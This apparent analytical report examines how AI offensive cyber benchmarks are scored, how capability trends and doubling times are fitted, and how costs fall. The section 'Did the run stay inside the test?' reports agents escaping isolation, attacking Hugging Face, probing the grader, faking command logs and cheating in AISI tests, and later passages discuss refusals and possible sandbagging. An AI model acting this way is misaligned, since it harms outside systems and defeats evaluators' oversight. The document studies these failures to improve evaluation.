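Some benchmarks create a new flag for every run. This prevents an agent from submitting a memorized flag, but the agent can still follow a memorized solution.

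### Is 100% achievable?

Some tasks are impossible because the files are incomplete, the instructions are vague, or the flaw can't produce the required effect. Lee and colleagues found problems in 26 of the 210 puzzles in their public collection, including missing files and faulty set-ups. Koyalwar discarded 6 of 60 web targets for similar reasons. If the highest achievable score is *C*, a raw score *s* can be rescaled as

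adjusted score = s / C

Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, so it sets the ceiling *C* at 95%. Adjusting for this ceiling raises Claude Mythos Preview's score from 83.1% to 87.5%. Epoch AI suspects that the true ceiling is lower, because the prompt doesn't make clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw and no other. Anthropic reports that its best models crash the program more than 95% of the time when crashes from any flaw count.

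The correction matters more for ExploitGym. Epoch AI assumes a ceiling of 65%, the midpoint of the creators' estimate of 60 to 70%, so a raw score of 40% becomes 40/65, or 62%. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) reported in *ExploitGym* that Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The table shows how the corrected scores depend on the assumed ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | A raw score of 40% | Mythos Preview (17.5% raw) | GPT-5.5 (13.4% raw) |
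|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 29% | 22% |
| 65% | 62% | 27% | 21% |
| 70% | 57% | 25% | 19% |
| 78% | 51% | 22% | 17% |

The last row comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which reports that before July 2026, 198 of the 898 tasks had no correct answer from any of the company's models. Each of the other 700 tasks, or 78%, must therefore have had a correct answer from at least one model, which is more than the creators thought possible. Either their estimate is too low, or some of those answers came from shortcuts. Shortcuts are a real possibility because OpenAI's scoring program at the time checked only the flag and not whether the agent had used the intended flaw.

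Rescaling scores to a benchmark's ceiling, the highest achievable score, doesn't change the ratio between two models' scores. Mythos Preview exploited 31% more flaws than GPT-5.5 whatever the ceiling. The ceiling does affect how close a benchmark is to saturation. A score of 60% leaves much to measure if the ceiling is near 100%, but almost nothing if it is just above 60%.

### Did the run stay inside the test?

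Impossible tasks also encourage agents to look for other ways to succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several models with reduced safeguards. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but some found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 198 that its models had never solved.

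METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying more to learn how the scoring program worked than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce correct flags without exploiting anything. But they had read that ExploitGym also checks the method, so they looked for ways to make their solutions appear legitimate. OpenAI's version didn't check the method, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

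OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, calling agents' attempts to look them up online "a primary driver" of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, since the agents could have looked for answers first and turned to the scoring program later. METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, which is unusually good evidence of what they were trying to do. However, its three investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

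An ExploitGym score from those runs would be invalid because the agents could submit a correct flag without building an exploit. The agents also shared their work, so their attempts were no longer independent, and pass@1 and pass@k would not have their usual meanings.

Yet the incident is strong evidence of capability. The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real systems, which few benchmarks require. The incident doesn't show what a single agent could do on an ordinary budget, because hundreds of agents took part and the ones mainly responsible used an enormous amount of computation. An evaluator in this position should discard the scores and report the intrusion separately.

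OpenAI discovered the activity through a security alert about unusual use of login credentials, not through the test results. Reading the transcripts might not have revealed it either. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. Studies of how agents get their flags depend on an accurate record, so evaluators also need logs that agents can't alter.

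The incident was extreme, but smaller violations are common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off an alarm. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet, while Anthropic's tended to bypass the restrictions of their test environment.

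Asking a model about its cheating is not a reliable check. When AISI did this, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing. It believes that no undetected cheating has affected its results, but says this will become harder to guarantee as models improve.

Koyalwar argues that agents often attack the test equipment because they can't distinguish it from the target. This is plausible, since both look to the agent like services on a network. Whether the agent could tell them apart matters for judging the model's intentions, but the score is wrong either way. Sometimes the evaluator is at fault, as with the misconfigured router in Zero Energy.

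### Could the score be too low?

Refusals are the simplest cause of a low score, and they are often easy to spot because the runs are short. In one set of runs by Kouremetis and colleagues, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of 23 tasks within six messages, and in 13 it never used a tool. The researchers excluded the whole set because it contained no real attempts.

Run lengths can also reveal less obvious cases of invalid scores. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Opus 4.7's successful runs averaged 22 minutes, but all its runs together averaged 14, so its failures must have been shorter on average than its successes. For the other six models, failures were longer, as expected of agents that keep trying until they run out of time. Opus 4.7 probably refused or gave up early on many tasks, even though safeguards were disabled, so its score is poor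 evidence that it was worse than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits.

Refusals can also prevent a test altogether. Koyalwar wanted to include Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but they refused the work, and completing Anthropic's verification process for security researchers didn't change that. So outside researchers may be least able to check the newest models, whose scores matter most.

Deliberate underperformance would be harder to detect than a refusal, because the model would appear to be trying. In 46 of the 54 failed runs that Koyalwar read for his audit, the model attacked the right flaw but didn't complete the exploit. In one run, the model named the correct technique three times and tried something else each time. Clumsiness is the more natural explanation for these failures, and they aren't evidence of deliberate underperformance. But Koyalwar couldn't determine how many of the models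 lacked the ability and how many would have succeeded in a better set-up. Two methods he tried gave answers that differed by a factor of about five. If evaluators can't separate those two causes, they would probably struggle to recognise a model that was failing on purpose.

A weak scaffold or a low token cap similarly lowers scores. Koyalwar found that changing his scaffold moved the results by more than four challenges out of 54. He therefore draws no conclusion from the difference between the closed models in his study, which together solved 48 challenges, and the open-weight models, which together solved 52. Evaluators who have never varied the scaffold don't know how large a difference between models must be to be meaningful.

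Finally, the evaluator may have tested an early *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved partway through development. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one did better on both cyber ranges. Epoch AI's larger collection of results also shows improvement between versions. On its combined index, the early version was about level with GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead of the trend, while the version that partners received in April was about seven months ahead.

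The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its partners was better than GPT-5.5. Some people concluded otherwise because the early results came from a different version, which was no better than GPT-5.5. A published score should therefore state the checkpoint, or at least the date of access.

### A checklist for published scores

- Find out whether anyone read the traces, and how many successes involved a real exploit.
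- Check whether the agent could search the internet, and whether the tasks became public before the model's training ended.
- Look for an estimate of the highest achievable score, and try the calculation with a higher and a lower one.
- Look for any account of agents leaving the test environment, and of what the evaluator did with those runs.
- Check how many runs ended in refusal or stopped unusually early.
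- Note the scaffold, the token budget and the exact version of the model.

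## Fitting a capability trend

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% on Cybench in 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym in 2026. Even if both scores are valid, researchers can't plot them on the same trend line because they come from different benchmarks. To fit a trend over several years, they need a common scale for models tested on different benchmarks.

METR built such a scale from the time people take to complete tasks. It found that the length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Other groups then applied the method to hacking. Epoch AI built a different scale that combines many benchmarks and does not require human completion times. On both scales, the models of April 2026 were above the earlier trend, but researchers disagree about how significant this is.

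### From test results to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then run an agent on every task, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and record each success or failure. Finally, they fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's probability of success at each task length. If *t* is the human time for a task,

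P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula uses the logarithm of time on the assumption that going from 5 minutes to 10 matters about as much as going from 5 hours to 10. Fitting the curve means finding the values of *h* and β that best match the recorded successes and failures.

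The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The odds of success at 80% are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.386/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours, or 192 minutes, and the slope is 0.6 per doubling. The 80% horizon is then 1.386/0.6, or 2.31, doublings shorter, a factor of about 5, which gives 39 minutes. The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how reliable it has to be.

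The slope in this example is invented, and the 80% horizon depends heavily on it. The horizon would be 17 minutes with a slope of 0.4 and 73 minutes with a slope of 1. Comparing one study's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon is meaningless without the slopes.

A few tasks can also distort the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique on an online forum, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because its failures on every task between two and four hours lowered the whole curve. That range contained only six samples, most of them from capture-the-flag contests.

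### From horizons to a doubling time

Researchers next plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithms. If *m* is the number of months since some starting date,

log₂ h = a + m / T

where *T* is the doubling time in months. The horizon then grows each year by a factor of 2^(12/T). A doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. If the slope β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both have the same doubling time.

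If every estimate of human time is twice the true time, every horizon is also twice as long as it should be, but the trend line only moves up and the doubling time *T* stays the same. *T* does change if the estimates are wrong by different factors for short and long tasks, because such errors stretch or compress the time scale.

### AISI's estimates

AISI fits its trend to its "narrow cyber suite" of self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. Human experts have completed over a third of the tasks while being timed, and AISI uses experts' time estimates for the rest. It reports 80% horizons with its low cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. With these settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

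In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering.

A few new models with horizons two or three times longer than expected could be enough to cut the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 within three months. Over the roughly 15 months from late 2024, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.7 if it doubles every 8 months and by a factor of 9.1 if it doubles every 4.7 months, so the two results differ by a factor of about 2.5. The two estimates may also cover different periods, since AISI gives no starting date for the one from November.

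AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. This suggests that no single model drives the estimate, but the check would miss an error that affects all of them, such as a poor estimate of how long the hardest tasks take people. METR's data are a better check because they come from different tasks. AISI calculates from them that the 80% horizon for software doubled every 4.2 months over a similar period.

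Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI fitted both trends before testing these models, so it could not have chosen the fits to make the models look exceptional.

Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more in AISI's suite on every attempt. If Sonnet 4.5 was on the 4.7-month trend, a model on the same trend in April 2026 would have had an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, it would solve an 8-hour task about 32% of the time. If the tasks were independent, it would have roughly one chance in a thousand of solving all six with one attempt at each. A flatter slope of 0.3 would raise that to about 4%. The chance would also be higher if the tasks call for similar skills, but luck still looks like a poor explanation for Mythos Preview's result.

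### The Lyptus study and its precursor

Another series began as a learning project by Peters (2025), *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. He applied METR's method to five cyber benchmarks whose tasks took people between half a second and 25 hours. He found that the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months and was 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025.

Peters later listed the study's weaknesses in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025). Each model had only one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the long tasks were capture-the-flag puzzles. In the discussion of the original study, he also accepted that the human times from Cybench, his main reference for other puzzles, weren't comparable with ordinary completion times, because Cybench records the fastest team's time and a typical expert would probably be slower.

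Peters later helped form Lyptus Research, which he describes in a progress note on his grant as a not-for-profit safety group based in Australia. Its larger study, published in spring 2026, used 291 tasks from seven benchmarks. Ten security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. The long tasks now included real software flaws from CVE-Bench and CyberGym as well as competition puzzles.

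Clark (2026) quotes the main results in *Import AI 452*. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019, and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024. The horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex (3.1 hours) and Claude Opus 4.6 (3.2 hours) were above both fitted lines.

The 9.8-month figure depends on very little early data. Only three of the fifteen models Clark lists (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) date from before 2024. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the series starts at 30 seconds for GPT-2. Going from 30 seconds to 3.2 hours in seven years takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 9.8 months, so the first and last points alone give the same doubling time as the full fit.

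The table gives the estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025, 50% horizon | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025, 50% and 80% horizons | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, 80% horizon since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, 50% horizon since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 50% horizon since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

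Recent studies agree fairly well on the doubling time but not on the horizons. The best models had a horizon of 6 minutes in Peters' study and 3.2 hours in the Lyptus study about eight months later, a 32-fold increase. A doubling time of 5.7 months would produce only a 2.6-fold increase over that period. Most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks, the human times and how the researchers ran the models. A claim such as "models can now do three-hour hacking tasks" therefore depends much more on one study's methods than a claim about the growth rate does.

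The growth rate also depends on which task times are used. Measured by the fastest teams' times, Cybench's tasks range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours, or 9.5 doublings. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the Lyptus study, gives a range of 37 minutes to 6.3 hours for the same benchmark, or 3.3 doublings. Lyptus may have used only some of the tasks. But if both ranges describe the same tasks, a model that advanced from the easiest to the hardest would gain almost three times as many doublings on the first scale as on the second, so its doubling time would be just over a third as long.

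### Ten hours or three?

Lyptus normally allowed 2 million tokens per task. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, an increase that large would take ten months. According to The Decoder, the researchers see this as a sign they are still underestimating the rate of improvement.

The 10.5-hour figure should be treated with caution for two reasons. According to the unsigned summary, the longest task in the study takes 6.8 hours, so the new horizon is an extrapolation beyond anything the model attempted. Lyptus also reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, according to the same summary. Retrying a model's failures while keeping its successes will raise its score even with no extra tokens.

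A second attempt could raise the 50% horizon from 3.1 to about 8.6 hours without any change in budget. If attempts are independent, two give a 50% chance of success on a task where one gives 29%. With a slope of 0.6, the single-attempt success rate falls to 29% at tasks 2.8 times as long as the 50% horizon. Real attempts at the same task often fail for the same reason, so the true effect is probably smaller, but some of the increase must be due to the retry. Rerunning every task at the larger budget would have separated the effect of the retry from that of the budget.

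Supporting the conclusion about the rate of progress also requires testing more than one model. A larger budget makes the trend steeper only if it helps new models more than old ones, and rerunning GPT-5.3 Codex alone can't show whether it does. AISI's work on token budgets found that it does, so the conclusion may well be right.

### Where the time horizon ran out

Mythos Preview's perfect results on AISI's longest tasks are strong evidence of progress, but they make its horizon almost impossible to measure. The curve can locate a horizon only if the model starts failing at some length. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, and a model that solves everything up to that length might have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. GPT-5.5 had nearly the same problem, since it solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the token cap. AISI therefore gives both models very large upper error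 bars.

The lower limit is also less certain than it looks. A model that solves only 61% of all tasks of this length would still solve six out of six about 5% of the time. More attempts at the same six tasks wouldn't reduce this uncertainty much, because it comes from how well those tasks represent other long tasks.

The human times are also weakest for the longest tasks. AISI has only a few timed human attempts for its six longest. Better data would be expensive, since timing three experts on each of 20 new 40-hour tasks would mean paying for 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than one person does in a year. AISI's two ranges contain longer attacks, but two were too few to estimate horizons.

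METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that its software time horizons have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as its tasks saturate. METR had made a mistake with regularisation, which discourages extreme values in a fit. Correcting it reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% cut equals only about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the trend still holds. But the horizons changed even though the tasks and results did not, which indicates that the fit is close to the limit of what it can measure.

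A time horizon measured with a token cap depends on how efficiently a model uses tokens as well as on which problems it can solve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports AISI's finding that token use rises steeply with human task time, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. Yet Mythos Preview solved tasks of eight hours and more with at most 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than that pattern would suggest. Some of its lead on AISI's measure may therefore come from using tokens efficiently rather than from solving problems that earlier models could never have solved.

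### An index of many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI avoids human times altogether. It is a modified version of the organisation's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses a curve much like the one for time horizons:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The fitting procedure estimates all three from a table of published scores. It can compare two models that never took the same test if scores from other models link the two tests. A model that scores well on a benchmark where most others fail gets a high *C*, and a new benchmark can extend the scale upwards after an old one saturates.

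The roughly fifteen benchmarks in the cyber version include AISI's puzzles and ranges, Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitBench, ExploitGym and OpenAI's private tests. They also include SCONE-Bench, an Anthropic collection of 405 programs on the Ethereum blockchain that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Only one, Microsoft's CTI-REALM, is explicitly about defence. It has models read threat reports and write rules to detect the threats described.

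Developers score their benchmarks differently. Some report the average success rate of a single attempt, while SCONE-Bench counts a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds. A generous rule makes the whole benchmark look easier, but the fit can allow for that with a lower *D*. Using different rules or budgets for different models on the same benchmark is a bigger problem.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the best models' scores since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of it newer models were. A model is 7 months ahead if the line reaches its score 7 months after the model's release. The partner version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

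Both intervals exclude zero, so chance variation in the scores is unlikely to explain either lead. The intervals overlap, so they are much weaker evidence about the gap between the two models. The interval for Mythos Preview is also wide. If the index and AISI's 4.7-month doubling time measured the same thing, a 3-month lead would mean a horizon about 1.6 times as long as expected, and a 13-month lead would mean one about 6.8 times as long.

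Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench, on which it did far better than earlier models. An index should work this way once its older tests are saturated, but the estimate then depends on a few tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym were also new, so their place on the scale depends on the few models that had taken both these and the older benchmarks.

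Epoch AI guessed that only 65% of ExploitGym's tasks are solvable, but found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. It left out Mythos Preview's successes on Cooling Tower because AISI hadn't published an average number of steps. Including them would probably have increased the model's lead.

### The case that nothing unusual happened

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, reached a different conclusion. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June, its executive director, Meserole, testified to a US congressional subcommittee that the latest models "follow a longstanding trendline" (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). He argued that policymakers could have seen the capabilities coming and should prepare for the trend to continue.

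Meserole's numerical evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in software. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%. Mythos Preview later scored 93%, which Meserole considers only slightly above the forecast.

Large improvements can look small when scores are near 100%, so it helps to convert percentages to odds, the number of successes per failure. A score of 60% is 1.5 successes per failure, 80% is 4, and 93% is about 13. The best models' odds of success rose 2.7-fold during 2025 and then 3.3-fold in the few months before Mythos Preview.

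Whether 93% was on trend depends on whether one extends the forecast or the actual scores. The forecast implied that the odds would grow about 4.5-fold a year, which would bring the score to 93% around the middle of 2026. Mythos Preview arrived in April, about two months early. The actual scores grew more slowly than forecast, and at their pace 93% would have taken until about March 2027, so Mythos Preview was almost a year early. These figures are rough because a few faulty tasks can change the odds greatly when only 7% of tasks remain unsolved. The comparison with the forecast supports Meserole, but the comparison with the actual scores suggests a jump.

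METR's data fit his argument better. Adding Mythos Preview to the software horizons shortens AISI's estimate of the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. One extra model can't move a fitted line very far, and METR's suite was close to saturation, but a dramatic jump in software skills would probably have changed the estimate more.

The choice of starting date can make almost any recent model appear to be above a long-term trend. Lyptus estimates a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Over two years, the shorter doubling time produces 3.4 times as much growth, so a model exactly on the trend since 2024 would be far above the trend since 2019. AISI and Epoch AI both found a further jump even when measured against recent, steeper trends, which makes the finding harder to dismiss.

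Meserole also points to a series of discoveries. A system in a US government competition found and patched a flaw in the SQLite database in 2024. University researchers found 15 zero-days with AI agents in spring 2025, and Google reported about 20 that summer. These show that the ability to find real flaws didn't appear suddenly in 2026. But the counts come from different teams searching different software with unknown budgets, so they can't establish a rate of progress or show that later models kept to that rate.

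Epoch AI's own counts have the same limitation. The number of serious vulnerabilities publicly recorded across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with Anthropic's credits to pay for vulnerability searches.

The two sides are therefore partly discussing different skills. Epoch AI claims a clear jump only in exploit writing. Meserole's evidence covers general programming and finding flaws, and doesn't measure exploit writing over time. He may be right that observers should have expected powerful models in 2026, but his testimony doesn't refute the finding that these models were ahead of schedule at exploit writing.

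### Results since June 2026

AISI wrote in spring that it couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Later models allow a partial test. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the old trend in April and progress then returned to that trend, the trend would not reach Mythos Preview's level until November, so no model released before then should have been better.

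Results differ on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview completed 29.2% of runs, and Mythos 5 completed 36.7% in June. GPT-6 Astra completed 59% in September, about twice Mythos Preview's rate. Even if Mythos Preview's original lead was only three months, the lowest value in Epoch AI's interval, that left just two months of ordinary progress for the score to double.

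This is evidence against an isolated jump, but it comes from only one private benchmark with ten scenarios. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the earlier results from different developers were comparable, but that check predates Astra's test. Progress was also uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, released between GPT-5.5 and Astra, scored 27%, slightly below Mythos Preview, but it did better than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

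AISI's statements became stronger over the same period. In July, it called the April models' gains some of the largest it had seen since it began testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that after the Astra models took over Zero Energy, AISI described progress since April as "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow. According to the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though the institute raised them throughout the year.

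Repeated forecasting errors in the same direction are better evidence of acceleration than one surprising model, but they don't give a new growth rate. The Zero Energy range can't give one either, because each model either always failed or always succeeded. Its results show that OpenAI's models crossed a threshold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but not how far beyond it the Astra models are. A slowdown between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore have shown up only in their costs.

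NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) uses stronger language in its title. The agency helped review Zero Energy and was responding to the same result, so its conclusion isn't a second measurement.

A permanent step up and a faster trend would also look alike for some months. After a step, new models would stay about seven months ahead of the old line, while under a faster trend their lead would keep growing. Telling them apart requires scores from several models, released on different dates, on a test that none has saturated. ExploitBench no longer works for this in its original form, since Astra scored 100% on it. FrontierCyber still leaves room for higher scores, but its published comparison covers only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Two models from one company can't distinguish a step from a faster trend, because a line fits any two points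 exactly.

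## Measuring how fast the price falls

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over Zero Energy in every run that finished, so only cost can distinguish them there. The median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about ten weeks later. Claims that AI hacking is getting cheaper at an extraordinary rate often confuse three prices, one of which has been rising.

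### Three prices

The *price per token* is what a company charges for each token its model reads or writes. The *price of a result* is the cost per success on a fixed task. The *price of a frontier run* is the cost of running the best available model on the hardest work it can do, so the work changes as models improve.

All three depend on the cost of a single attempt:

cost of an attempt = price per token × tokens used

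*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the price of a record score can rise while the price of a fixed score falls. If tokens become 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, a run at the new record costs 10 times as much as a run at the old record did. A run at the old score now costs a tenth of what it used to.

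Token use in cyber tests has grown even more than in this example. The first Cybench agents, in 2024, could use at most about 120,000 tokens per attempt, assuming their token limits applied to each of the 15 steps. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 600 times as many. Even if tokens had become ten times cheaper, the newer run would cost about 60 times as much. It also achieves far more, taking over a company network instead of solving one puzzle.

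### Evidence from outside cyber

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the price of a result on three general benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (software repair). They multiplied the tokens that each model used by archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost of the benchmark run) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

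where *t* is time in years and the logit is the logarithm of the odds of success. Because the equation holds the score constant, *b₂* measures how fast the cost of a given score changes, and the cost falls each year by a factor of e^(−b₂). The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

By this measure, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, 11.7-fold on AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Of the three, SWE-bench Verified is most like hacking, because an agent works on real code over many turns, but it provides the weakest evidence. Its estimate comes from 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold annual fall to a moderate rise.

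The rate also depends on the score required. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark, though each benchmark had only five to seven record holders.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied the price per token, using 21,024 list prices from 86 providers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by about 7% a year, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The rates differ because companies usually release a better model at a similar price rather than cut the price of an existing one. The price of a given level of capability therefore fell in steps as new models appeared. Half of the decline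 came in two months, February and September 2025, and there was none between January and July 2026.

The 40% figure depends heavily on how Zhu measured capability. Leaving out six benchmarks that the models may have seen in training hardly changed how the models ranked, but it changed the estimated distances between them, which the price index is based on. Across methods, the central estimate ranged from 29% to 59% a year.

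| Price | What stays fixed | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, same model | The model | Falls about 7% (Zhu) |
| Per token, same capability | The estimated capability | Falls about 40% (Zhu) |
| Of a result | The benchmark score | Falls 5-fold to 10-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) |
| Of a frontier run | Only that the model is the best available | Rises 3-fold to 18-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) |

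A 40% fall is a factor of only about 1.7, far less than 5 or 10. Part of the difference is that Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the ones with the best combination of score and price. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model benefits from the faster fall. Most companies have contracts and approved suppliers, so attackers can probably switch more easily, and the faster rate is likely more relevant to them.

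Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. The log price rose by 0.79 a year in one version of the series and fell by 0.48 in another, and every interval included zero. The main problem was that a data supplier had counted each model's tokens only once, in summer 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate, so they can't confirm or refute it.

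### Zero Energy

The change from $429 to $168 is a 61% fall in the price of a result, since both models reached the same goal on the same network. Neither model failed a completed run, so the fall must come from cheaper tokens, lower token use, or both:

168 / 429 = 0.39 = (ratio of prices per token) × (ratio of tokens used)

The published figures don't allow an exact split of the 61% fall between list price and token use. Help Net Security gives a token count for GPT-6.2 Astra but not for GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI cut its list price by 20%, which is unconfirmed, the newer model would have used about 51% fewer tokens (0.39/0.80 ≈ 0.49). On a logarithmic scale, used so that the shares add up, the price cut would account for about a quarter of the fall and lower token use for three-quarters. Without a price cut, lower token use would explain the whole fall.

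The running times also suggest that token use fell. The median run shortened from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra, while the cost per hour barely changed, from about $10 to $11. A model that makes fewer false starts would produce this pattern, but it doesn't prove that token use fell, because a model that generates text faster could use the same number of tokens in less time.

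Even a token count for both models might not answer the question, because companies charge different prices for different kinds of token. A blog post by the company Falcon Internet, a weak source for OpenAI's prices, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, 73.1 million tokens would cost at least $731, or $585 after a 20% cut. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. Unless OpenAI cut its prices by far more than 20%, most of the tokens must have been *cached input*, which is text the model had already processed on an earlier turn and which developers sell at a discount.

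*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how much the mix of token types affects the cost of coding agents. At the list prices of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cached input made up 90% to 94% of tokens but only 27% to 38% of spending. Output made up 3% to 4% of tokens and at least half of spending. These shares imply that an output token cost about 50 times as much as a cached one. If one more token in every hundred had been output instead of cached input, the bill would have been about 15% higher, with almost no change in the token count.

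According to Falcon Internet, GPT-6 Astra's list price was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the price per token rose while taking over Zero Energy went from impossible to costing $429. Irregular found that Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber were much cheaper than Sol's, but it assumed equal prices per token. At the prices Falcon Internet lists, a successful Astra run would be cheaper only if it used less than 40% as many tokens as a successful Sol run.

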